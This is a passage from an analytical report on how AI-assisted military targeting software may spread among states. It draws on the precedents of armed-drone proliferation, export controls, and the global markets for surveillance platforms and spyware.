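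The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) grants that the Gillis have a strong case for very advanced systems that draw on a wide industrial base. Their argument is weaker for simpler equipment, particularly when it is for sale. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. A year later, Azerbaijan destroyed Armenian armour with drones bought from Turkey and Israel, without having mastered how to make them.

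Few states will build a rival to Maven, but many can buy one, because the supplier's engineers bring the know-how with them. The buyer comes to depend on those engineers. Any army can read and copy written doctrine like NATO's *AJP-3.9*, but the judgement behind it, such as when to switch off an unreliable algorithm, is tacit. An army would have to learn it from people who have done the work, through postings and joint exercises, much as Al Qaeda got its training from Hezbollah.

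### Buying what modern armies have

States also copy other militaries for the sake of appearances. On this view, governments share an idea of what a modern military looks like and adopt its features whether or not they need them. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army, which after independence copied the form of more powerful armies against its own interest. It had grown out of a guerrilla campaign, yet it organised itself for conventional war, which it had little hope of winning against Britain.

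Prestige explanations are hard to test, because a state that buys a useful weapon for prestige looks the same as one that buys it for defence. The Irish case partly avoids this problem, since prestige explains a choice that security would have ruled out. Horowitz points out that cultural explanations have a related problem, since an observer may call a military open to innovation only because it has innovated. He suggests measuring cultural openness in advance, and points to Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire as a start.

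Targeting software suits states that care about appearances because it comes from a well-known company, gives them a contract to announce, and lets them keep their existing tanks and aircraft. States without a serious enemy would buy it but use it little. Changing doctrine would do much less for their image, since outsiders can't see who approves a strike. These states might publish principles on responsible military AI while the same officers continue to approve every target.

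### Skills and institutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and national power, starts with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that change whole economies. Bayer (2023), in *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, a bachelor's thesis from Munich, lists the three criteria that Ding and Allan Dafoe use to identify them: they keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefit only when other things change around them. For example, factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rearranged the shop floor. Ding concludes that the state that spreads ordinary competence most widely gains the advantage, even if another state invented the technology.

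The argument depends on AI being a technology of this kind, and Ding concedes that such forecasts are speculative. A stronger objection applies to targeting. Maven is a finished product, and a buyer needs trained operators for it, whatever the country's general level of engineering skill. The best reply is that Maven does not come with usable data, secure networks or officers who can tell when a model has gone wrong. Steckler, who draws on both Horowitz and Ding, expects software to be easier to build and scale than autonomous drones but still to face institutional inertia and problems connecting systems. He illustrates that inertia with the US Army's fitness test. The Army began developing a replacement in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

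Ding's reasoning therefore implies that many militaries would license AI targeting software but far fewer would field it usefully, mostly those with software-literate people at every level. Doctrine would change later still, because officers who do not understand a confidence score are unlikely to write a sensible rule about it.

### Where the forecasts differ

All five explanations are consistent with wide sales of software. They differ on what happens after the sale, because cleaning data and delegating the power to strike are hard for an organisation even when the licence is cheap. Suppose two states buy the same platform in 2027, one rich with no immediate enemy and the other poorer and at war.

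If competition drives adoption, the state at war changes its approval rules within a year or two, and the rich state has no reason to change its own. Horowitz would expect the outcome to depend on how settled each army's hierarchy is, and would expect even an army under threat to resist if its colonels kept their influence. The Gillis' reasoning also favours the state at war, because its staff get daily practice. Status explains why the rich state bought the technology but gives it no motive to go further. On Ding's view, the rich state could eventually overtake the other if it had more engineers in uniform.

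Rapid change in a wartime army would be poor evidence for choosing between these theories, because the army would be facing a threat and gaining experience at the same time. A threatened state that had used the software for several years and still sent every target to a senior officer would be better evidence, and would count against Waltz and for Horowitz. A secure state that delegated strike authority in peacetime would also count against Waltz, and would suggest that skills or flexible institutions can produce change without a threat. Steckler takes a middle position on the American case, arguing that a total war with an equal enemy would remove most barriers to military AI, but that some technical and industrial ones would remain and the changes might come too late.

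States may also reorganise in different directions. Horowitz suggests that AI appeals to autocracies because they distrust their own people and can hand some decisions to algorithms. An autocrat might use a targeting platform to move every strike approval to the capital, while a democracy might use the same platform to let a captain decide. Both would have changed their doctrine to use the software, so a count of adopters would group them together even though one centralises the power to strike and the other delegates it.

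### Cost against organisational change

Horowitz's two demands can form the axes of a grid. He placed carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, and the other placements are judgements based on his reasoning.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **High cost** | Nuclear weapons | Aircraft carriers |
| **Low cost** | Spyware, targeting software, armed drones | Targeting doctrine, suicide bombing |

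"Low" is relative to the most expensive weapons. The newest American carrier costs more than $13 billion, while Maven's contract ceiling is roughly $10,000 per user. Spyware fits easily into the bottom left because a security service that already taps phones can add it without changing its purpose or chain of command.

Armed drones fall near the boundary between innovations limited mainly by money and those limited mainly by organizational change. An air force can fly a few of them against targets near its border with modest changes, but distant campaigns require communications networks that most countries lack. "The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?" by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli stresses this obstacle. Targeting software is also near the boundary, but it requires more organizational change when an army uses it to cut staff. Doctrine costs almost nothing to write, but it is hard to adopt because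 some officers would lose authority.

In Horowitz's theory, cheap innovations threaten established powers, while innovations that require major organisational change give early adopters a longer lead. By this logic, a small state could obtain targeting software much like America's but remain years behind in using it.

Rules built into the software, of the kind Britain wants, could move doctrine to the left of the grid. An exported product could arrive with approval thresholds already set, and a buyer's staff might adopt another country's rule by leaving the default alone. Such doctrine could spread as fast as the software, though a commander could later change the setting.

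## The drone precedent

Armed drones fall in the same cell as targeting software on the grid of cost against organisational change, and researchers have counted their spread more carefully than that of almost any other recent military technology. This makes them a good reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate for a new one. The relevant counts cover armed MALE drones (reusable medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft such as the American Reaper or the Turkish Bayraktar TB2). The counts exclude the small quadcopters and one-way attack drones that dominate the news from Ukraine.

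### From three operators to fifty-four

In 2008 three states had armed MALE drones. The United States carried out its first strike with one in Afghanistan in November 2001, reports of Israeli strikes on Palestinians began in 2004, and Britain's first strike came in May 2008. These dates come from *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list that the British campaign group Drone Wars UK keeps up to date.

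By the end of 2015, about ten states had armed drones. Dillow (2016), in *All of These Countries Now Have Armed Drones*, gave "at least 10", based on a list from the think tank New America. The delivery dates on Drone Wars UK's list also give ten for that year, but with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in place of New America's Somalia and South Africa. Secrecy makes such disagreements likely. Nigeria's Chinese drones became public in January 2015 only because photographs of a crashed one appeared on social media.

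The number then rose much faster. The figures below from 2021 onward are Drone Wars UK's own. The March 2025 figure comes from its *Armed Drone Proliferation* and the rest from its *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*.

| Date | States with armed MALE drones |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 3 |
| End of 2015 | About 10 |
| Start of 2021 | 20 |
| May 2022 | 26 |
| March 2023 | 34 |
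| End of 2023 | 43 |
| March 2025 | 48 |
| November 2026 | 54 |

A recount of the November 2026 list confirms 54 entries. Only 22 of those states have reportedly carried out strikes with their drones.

| Strikes | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 22 | Azerbaijan, Burkina Faso, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Djibouti, Ethiopia, France, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Mali, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, Rwanda, Sudan, Turkey, Ukraine, UAE, United Kingdom, United States |
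| Unclear | 5 | Chad, Egypt, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Somalia |
| None reported | 27 | Albania, Algeria, Bangladesh, Belgium, China, Croatia, Germany, Indonesia, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kosovo, Kuwait, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia, Maldives, Netherlands, Poland, Qatar, Romania, Serbia, Spain, Togo, Tunisia, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |

The evidence for the 22 ranges from official announcements to likely use, such as Russia's likely use of its Orion drone in Ukraine. Two of the 54 are also doubtful as state operators. The Libyan entry refers to the Libyan National Army, an eastern faction, and Turkey says the drones in Somalia belong to its own forces there.

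The number of states with armed drones grew in bursts after new sellers entered the market. About one state a year acquired them until 2015, and about two a year from 2016 to 2020. Nine of the eleven states that acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. From 2021 through 2023, the rate rose to nearly eight a year. Turkey drove that increase, and it has supplied the first armed drones of 24 of the 34 states that have acquired them since 2021.

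Since the end of 2023 the rate has halved, to about four a year. Drone Wars UK suggests that Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the TB2, may have more orders than it can fill. Alternatively, most states that want such drones and can pay for them may already have them, or buyers may be waiting to see whether one-way attack drones are a better purchase. A backlog at Baykar should lengthen the queue of expected buyers, but on the group's own lists it shrank from 14 states in March 2023 to eight in November 2026, which fits both of the other explanations. Only two of those eight, Angola and Bosnia, are waiting for Turkish drones, and the reported causes of delay are Angola's finances and a tax problem over Bosnia's drones.

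### Who bought them

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset of drone proliferation to test whether states' interests or their capacities mattered more. In the early years, states with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. A state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

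Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, followed countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that up to 2010 regime type had no significant effect on whether they pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. They attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which removed an obstacle mainly for non-democracies. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, which supports the prestige explanation of why militaries copy one another.

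In their magazine article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) counted three states with armed drones before 2011 and 18 more by 2019. The total of 21 is within a state or two of Drone Wars UK's figure for the start of 2021. According to the full text, which Majalla republished, 11 of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

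There were only 18 acquisitions, so a few different decisions would have changed that ratio substantially. The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than it looks. Only three states obtained armed drones before 2011, so an effect of regime type on acquisition would have been hard to detect, although the study also covered states that tried to get them. More recent purchases suggest that the pattern depended on the seller. Since Turkey replaced China as the main exporter, Poland, Romania, Croatia and Albania have bought Turkish drones, and so have Mali and Burkina Faso under military rule.

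The widest dataset is the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers 633 transfers of military drones of every size between 1995 and September 2023, including leases and gifts. Each transfer is a deal, so one state can account for many of them. Of the 84 transfers to Africa, 51 took place from 2020 onward. China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries from 2018. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, or roughly 45, 18 and six sales. These shares exclude other exporters, such as Israel and Iran.

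### How American restraint sent buyers elsewhere

The United States made the best-known armed drone but sold it to almost nobody for a decade, mainly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR is a voluntary export-control arrangement that the United States and six other governments set up in 1987 and that now has 35 members. It was meant to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Members accept a strong presumption against exporting anything in Category I, which includes any unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, 2025).

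The Missile Technology Control Regime's limits on range and payload made sense for drones in 1987, because most drones then flew one way, for example to test the accuracy of missiles. A Reaper returns to base, but it exceeds both limits, so Washington had to treat a request for Reapers much as it would a request for long-range missiles. Between 2011 and 2019, the United States exported armed drones only to France.

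Other sellers had more freedom. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines but never joined the regime, and it claims that its export models fall just below the Category I limits. Turkey is a member, but the TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial does not apply. Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, all close defence partners of the United States, bought Chinese drones. "Countries that wanted armed drones only had one choice: China," the air-power researcher Justin Bronk said in The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021).

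Chinese drones were also cheaper and came with fewer conditions. Dillow cites analysts who estimated that a CH-4, China's imitation of the Reaper, cost about a quarter as much as the original. A 2015 American policy required buyers of American drones to obey international law and not to use them for unlawful force against their own people. A government that planned to bomb insurgents at home might have preferred the CH-4 even if Washington had offered it a Reaper at the same price.

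Later changes in US policy help to separate these causes. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, where the presumption of denial does not apply. The Biden administration kept that policy. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after the change, at least up to September 2023, which suggests that the MTCR alone had not driven buyers away. Turkey had meanwhile won buyers with low prices, quick delivery and publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Some later orders, including those from Denmark and Canada, will add American customers once the drones arrive.

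In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports the way it reviews fighter jet exports. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) compares the new treatment to that of the F-16. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China, and the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the change one of a series of modest efforts and argues for more radical reform. Fourteen months later, Drone Wars UK's entry for Saudi Arabia still described only Chinese and Turkish drones.

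The MTCR opened the drone market to other sellers, and price, speed and easier terms then helped them keep it. The regime did hold back some states, chiefly democracies that wanted American drones and would not buy Chinese ones. But China had a substitute on the market within a few years, and it did not have to match the Reaper to attract buyers. Refusing to sell targeting software would likewise limit its spread only while buyers have no acceptable substitute.

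### A forecast that drone strikes would not spread

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli applied their argument about know-how to loitering munitions, reconnaissance drones and autonomous combat aircraft. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them, and concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated. In a shorter version for The Diplomat, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), they predicted that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". They noted that a single Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and that a military satellite programme for long-range flights costs billions of dollars.

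The prediction was wrong. At least six states had carried out drone strikes when the Gillis made it, and 22 have now reportedly done so. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, a second article by the Gillis, published in The Diplomat in May 2016, cited Turkey as a country that had not managed to build its own Predator, the Reaper's simpler predecessor. Turkey's army had taken delivery of its first six TB2s that March and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. The Gillis also thought that drone wars between states were unviable in the near future, since nearly every country outside the United States, Britain and Russia had struck only inside its own borders. Azerbaijan fought such a war against Armenia in 2020, and by March 2023 Drone Wars UK had counted 12 states that had used armed drones across a border.

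The Gillis were wrong partly because they treated the difficulty of building drones as a limit on who could have them. They cited France, which tried for about 15 years to develop a long-range drone and then bought the Reaper, as evidence that other countries were not catching up. But states much poorer than France could soon buy drones too.

The staffing argument had a similar flaw, because it held only if buyers wanted to fight as the United States does. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, had already told Dillow that drone owners were dividing into two tiers. A few states could operate drones across the world, while others flew Chinese models within a few hundred miles of the controller, which was enough to attack insurgents at home. Sellers also supplied much of the organisation that buyers lacked. Baykar trained Qatar's pilots in four months and promised two years of support.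 Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in combat that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have been flying them.

The Gillis' argument about military power has held up better. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), who include both brothers, examined the use of MALE drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that the drones remained vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and needed expensive supporting equipment and skilled staff to be effective. Ukraine's experience is consistent with these findings. Its TB2s struck many advancing Russian units in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but observers have rarely seen them since that August. Iraq had trouble keeping its drones flying, and a 2019 US military report suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left it with one working CH-4.

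Some of the Gillis' contemporaries made better forecasts by separating the spread of drones from their importance. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected more states to acquire armed drones and to use them mainly against terrorists and domestic opponents, with little effect on wars between states. By early 2024, Drone Wars UK had counted 15 states that had used armed drones at home and 12 that had used them abroad.

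Forecasters also overestimated how fast armed drones would spread. In 2014 the magazine Defense One ran a headline saying that every country would have them within ten years. Ten years later, fewer than 50 countries, about a quarter of the world's states, had armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones. The forecast would look better if small drones carrying grenades counted, which is a reason to define adoption before making a forecast.

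### Owning a drone and using one

Turkmenistan displayed three armed TB2s at a military parade in October 2021 and again a year later. Drone Wars UK does not know whether they work and suggests the government may have bought them for prestige. It says the same of Kyrgyzstan's TB2s and of the two Chinese drones that Kazakhstan has had since 2017. Jordan did try to use its six Chinese drones, reportedly disliked them, and put them up for sale.

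A forecaster who counted only purchases would give Turkmenistan the same weight as Turkey. By the four marks of adoption, Turkmenistan has access to armed drones but has shown no fielding beyond a parade. A state could easily buy targeting software and not field it either, and outsiders would be even less likely to notice than they are with an aircraft that never flies.

Half of the 54 states have no reported strikes, but some of these states use their drones for other missions. Crews in Belgium fly the country's MQ-9Bs from Sicily on NATO patrols of the Mediterranean, and the Maldives uses its TB2s for maritime surveillance. China has a large fleet and exports drones widely, yet there is no sign that it has used one for a strike in a conflict. Most of the states without reported strikes have not been at war since they acquired their drones, so a low rate of combat use is weak evidence about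 whether a military could use a system if it had to.

European purchases of Reapers offer a closer parallel to the gap between software and doctrine. Several governments bought the aircraft unarmed, for surveillance, and took years to arm it. France flew unarmed Reapers from 2014 and carried out its first strike with one in December 2019. Italy bought Reapers in 2014 but had armed ones in operation only in late 2023, after budget problems and political opposition. The Netherlands began training on its Reapers in 2022 and confirmed in August 2026 that it was flying them with weapons. Spain received its first Reaper in 2019 and agreed to buy missiles for it in 2023. These delays were partly due to American permission and missile orders, and partly to the political question of whether to use drones for strikes at all.

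Armies at war took far less time. Burkina Faso received its TB2s in April and May 2022, and by August victims' families were blaming drones for air strikes in which, the army admitted, up to 37 civilians had died. Drone Wars UK has found reports that MALE drone strikes by 11 of the 17 African states operating these aircraft caused serious civilian harm. These armies learned to strike with drones, but they did not necessarily adopt the checks that American or British doctrine requires before a strike. A count of strike users therefore measures combat use, and none of the drone data measures doctrine.

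### Four premises of the analogy

The case for using drones to forecast the spread of AI-assisted targeting rests on four similarities. Armed drones spread from three states to 54 in 18 years because many states wanted them, some sellers did little to vet buyers, buyers could use them without reorganising, and everyone could see the results. If targeting software shares these features, it should spread in a similar way, but the four similarities do not all hold equally well.

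Demand for targeting software is strong, but it comes from different states than the demand for drones. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* reports that Britain plans to spend more than £5 billion on military AI over four years, in addition to funding its Digital Targeting Web. Britain is preparing for a large war, whereas many drone buyers have been fighting insurgents, and an air force that strikes one camp a week gains little from a system that ranks a thousand targets. But any state that flies surveillance drones collects more video than its analysts can watch, which is the problem Project Maven was created to solve. The 54 drone operators are therefore plausible customers for software that sifts video, but fewer of them are plausible customers for a complete targeting platform.

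The premise about sellers holds in law but is so far unproven in the market. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that no dedicated binding instrument governs even armed drones, and the MTCR's limits on range and payload were never meant for software that ranks targets. But weak rules alone did not spread drones. The number of states with armed drones stayed at about three until China began exporting them, and rose sharply when Turkey did. The evidence behind the nineteen-state count of targeting software includes no Chinese or Turkish platform with a foreign customer. If one appears, the drone record suggests that adoption could speed up within a few years and spread to buyers whom American firms do not serve.

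The analogy is weakest on organisational burden. A drone's own camera produces the data its crew needs, whereas a targeting platform depends on data the buyer must already collect and connect. A supplier can also lend a drone crew, as Turkey may have done for Azerbaijan, and could lend engineers to run targeting software, but it cannot so easily lend a general to approve the buyer's targets. The analogy holds fairly well for access to the technology, partly for fielding it, and hardly at all for changing doctrine.

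Militaries bought drones because they could see the results in video the drones recorded. Iraq released video of its first strike on Islamic State fighters in December 2015, and footage of strikes by Burkina Faso and Mali reached the media in 2023. A video of a missile hitting a launcher looks the same whether software or a large staff chose the target, so buyers of targeting software have to rely on what the user or the vendor tells them. Such claims can still create demand, but they are easier to doubt than footage.

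The drone record is also biased. People remember armed drones as a precedent because they spread, while innovations that stalled, such as aircraft carriers, attract fewer datasets, so a forecaster who used drones alone would start with too high an estimate. The drone record is a reasonable first estimate for access to targeting software and something of an upper limit for fielding. For doctrine, the time European governments took to arm their Reapers is a better guide than the number of states that bought drones.

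The answer also depends on which year of the drone record corresponds to the present. Three states have clearly used AI-assisted targeting in combat, the same number that had armed drones in 2008. On that basis, 2031 corresponds to 2013, when still only three states were actively using armed drones, according to a Drone Wars UK study summarised in Geographical Imaginations' *Drone Wars* (2018). But if NATO's system counts, eight states have access to an AI targeting system, which is closer to the ten that had armed drones at the end of 2015. In that case, 2031 corresponds to the start of 2021, when 20 states had armed drones and Turkish exports were about to increase sharply.

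## The surveillance-technology precedent

Surveillance platforms are a better guide to the spread of targeting software than armed drones are. Both kinds of software work only after the buyer has connected its own data, while a drone carries its own camera. Since about 2008 governments have bought "safe city" systems, which combine camera feeds, number-plate readers, face recognition and police records in one command centre. The supplier connects the parts, trains the staff and often leaves engineers behind, much as a supplier of targeting software does. Palantir, the builder of Maven, sells both kinds of software, and *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found its surveillance technology in nine countries.

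Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that sells more of these platforms than anyone else, describes them in military terms. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) quotes the company's description of the product as "Collaborative-C4ISR". In military use, C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Huawei's version replaces "computers" with "cloud".

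### Counting the buyers

Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, tried in 2019 to list every country whose government used AI for surveillance. His small team searched news reports, company documents and academic work country by country, and accepted weak sources only when several agreed. They found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. One documented system was enough to qualify, so a country with face-recognition cameras in a single city counted the same as China. The team left out Angola, Hungary and several others where the evidence was circumstantial.

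The total rose to 97 of 179 when Feldstein (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. But he had also added a category, social media monitoring, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The three older categories are a better guide to the change.

| Type of system | Countries, 2019 | Countries, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 56 | 64 |
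| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media monitoring | Not counted | 38 |
| Any of these | 75 | 97 |

Platforms, which most closely resemble targeting software, grew the slowest, by about a seventh in three years, and some of that growth may come from better searching.

Sheena Greitens, a political scientist, counted only Chinese platforms that combined and analysed data for a command centre, so a city that had merely bought Chinese cameras did not qualify. Her team searched in English, French, Spanish and Chinese and found such platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Her total is higher than Feldstein's 56, even though her definition was stricter and limited to one country's vendors, probably because she counted every adoption since 2008, while he recorded what he could document as current.

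Other counts from the same two years range from 18 countries (Freedom House) to more than 100 (Huawei's own figure), with two think tanks counting 43 and 52. Greitens expects the true number to lie between the outsiders' counts and Huawei's. Freedom House found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries in 2018, and Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65 a year later. He read the gap as growth, but a near-tripling in one year is more likely to reflect a difference in method. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* adds that none of these figures shows how governments use what they bought.

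For a forecast, the difference between the counts matters as much as any one of them. Researchers studying the same market at the same time produced counts that differed more than fivefold, even though sellers published case studies, and targeting software will be harder to count.

Even so, surveillance technology spread quickly. It reached the 80 countries on Greitens's list in eleven years, while armed drones reached about 21 states over the same period. Part of the difference is that a country can make her list if a single city adopts the technology, whereas operating armed drones requires an air force or something like one. The rest probably reflects price, the number of possible buyers in each country and how eager the sellers were.

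### Democracies, autocracies and unrest

Feldstein concluded that regime type poorly predicts which countries adopt AI surveillance. In 2019, 51 percent of advanced democracies used it, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Feldstein (2022) reported in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that democracies made up 52 of the 97 adopters by 2022. Greitens also found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of Chinese platforms. High crime rates and strategic importance to China made adoption more likely.

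The main finding of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and to import it from China. The researchers started from the 1,300 references behind Feldstein's first index and found that 313 described actual sales. They then searched the websites and press coverage of thousands of surveillance firms. The resulting dataset has 1,636 deals from 36 exporting countries to 136 importers between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States.

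Most of the disagreement comes from using different comparisons. Beraja and colleagues measured imports of surveillance AI relative to imports of other advanced technology, such as robotics, because autocracies tend to be poorer and buy less of everything advanced. In absolute numbers, the mature democracies in their sample averaged 18.2 deals each and the other countries 8.5. The order reversed only for Chinese suppliers, with mature democracies averaging 1.6 deals and the other countries 2.2. So regime type affects whom a government buys from more than whether it buys. The drone market under Chinese dominance looked similar, and in both markets, which governments bought depended in large part on who was selling.

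The same study has the best evidence on timing. The economists compared each country's purchases with its level of protest, violence and other unrest each year. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal with a Chinese supplier that year rose by 7 percentage points, or nearly 10 once they allowed for national trends and trade. The smaller estimate is statistically shaky. Data on both unrest and deals also come from public reporting, so heavy news coverage in a given year could inflate both. But if news coverage fully explained the link, deals with American suppliers should also have risen with unrest, and they did not. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to the surveillance deals.

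If demand for targeting software follows the same pattern, states should order it within a year or so of a threat. That threat would come from neighbours' armies or insurgents, rather than from the crowds that drive demand for cameras.

Political ties affect the choice of supplier too. Greitens (2025), in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, told a US congressional commission that the strongest predictor of receiving Chinese surveillance technology was the level of a country's strategic partnership with Beijing. But she also described a growing group of countries, including Hungary, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, that take security help from both China and the United States. Feldstein found that Saudi Arabia similarly mixed suppliers, buying safe-city systems from Huawei, interception technology from Britain's BAE and face-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC. A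 forecast that assigns each state to one bloc's targeting software would miss buyers like these.

### Loans, resident engineers and idle cameras

Chinese surveillance technology is often sold with a Chinese loan. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, might lend $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to such a deal for 12,000 cameras, with a loan covering about 94 percent of a price close to $400 million. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese systems of this kind. Nigeria ($470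 million) and Mauritius ($456 million) spent the most. The true total is higher, because two of the 11 countries had no figures.

It is less clear that the loans caused the sales. Beraja and colleagues found no evidence that countries receiving more Chinese aid, including official lending, bought more Chinese surveillance AI. However, they tested aid in general rather than loans tied to camera contracts, and their sample covered only the hundred largest economies. Their result doesn't contradict Feldstein's narrower claim that cheap loans matter most for countries such as Laos and Uganda, which might otherwise have gone without the technology. A seller of targeting software would probably also have to offer loans to win customers at that income level.

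The engineers who come with a platform can end up doing the customer's work. Feldstein recounts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials intercept opponents' messages and track their phones. Huawei staff also encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the video system there, and Uganda then bought a similar one for $126 million. Together, the technical help, the visit and the sale transferred tacit know-how that written manuals leave out. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the African study, also describes long-term dependence on outside vendors for maintenance, management and upgrades.

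This kind of dependence is negotiable. After a public row over Huawei's project in Malta, its director promised that Huawei would neither operate the equipment nor have direct access to it, even for technical support. The Philippine interior minister gave a similar assurance about data. Defence ministries are likely to insist on restrictions at least as strict, which would slow installation.

Many of the systems have achieved little. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. A Kenyan smart-city project had barely started after thirteen years. Thai officials boasted of a smart city in Phuket that, according to a local technology expert, amounted to free Wi-Fi for tourists. Feldstein blames systems that could not exchange data and a shortage of skills, problems that also affect targeting platforms. Of the four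 marks of adoption, these governments have only access and minimal fielding.

The failures did not stop other governments from buying. The African researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime anywhere they looked, and Greitens had called the evidence on effects "thin to nonexistent" in 2020, after 80 countries had signed up. Drone buyers could at least watch videos of strikes, but surveillance platforms spread without any such proof. This weakens the argument that a lack of visible results will slow the spread of targeting software. However, a camera intimidates people whether or not anyone watches the feed, which is why Philippine critics called their system "security theater". A targeting platform has that effect only if it is used or the buyer can persuade its enemies that it works.

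### Spyware after the American blacklist

Spyware, software that gives an outsider secret access to a phone or computer, has spread nearly as widely. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices since 2011, and 56 of those governments bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. They rank some democracies among the worst offenders. Many of these governments buy such tools because they cannot build them. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts Investigating the Role of Intermediaries* (2026) makes the same point about the whole market for hacking tools.

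Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), in *Mythical Beasts*, counted 561 companies, investors and individuals on the sellers' side of the market, in 46 countries, between 1992 and 2024. The previous edition counted 435 in 42 countries. The increase overstates the market's growth, because only 43 of the 130 new entries dated from 2024 and the researchers had missed the other 87 in the previous edition.

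Spyware is useful to a forecaster mainly because governments tried to stop it. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, and a smaller rival, Candiru, on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply them with technology. In 2022 the defence contractor L3Harris dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected, and in 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangered national security. In a private lawsuit, a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, though a judge later cut the punitive part to $4 million and barred the firm from targeting WhatsApp again.

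Neither firm disappeared. Candiru had changed its registered name several times before the listing and now trades as Saito Tech. An American company, Integrity Partners, invested in it in early 2025, since the list restricts exports to a company but does not forbid owning part of it. Hacking Team, an Italian vendor whose files a hacker published in 2015, survives as Memento Labs. Vendors were renaming themselves before Washington acted, and Graham and colleagues found new names and moves between jurisdictions about as common in 2024 as before. Their data may exaggerate survival, since they treated a firm as active when they found no evidence either way.

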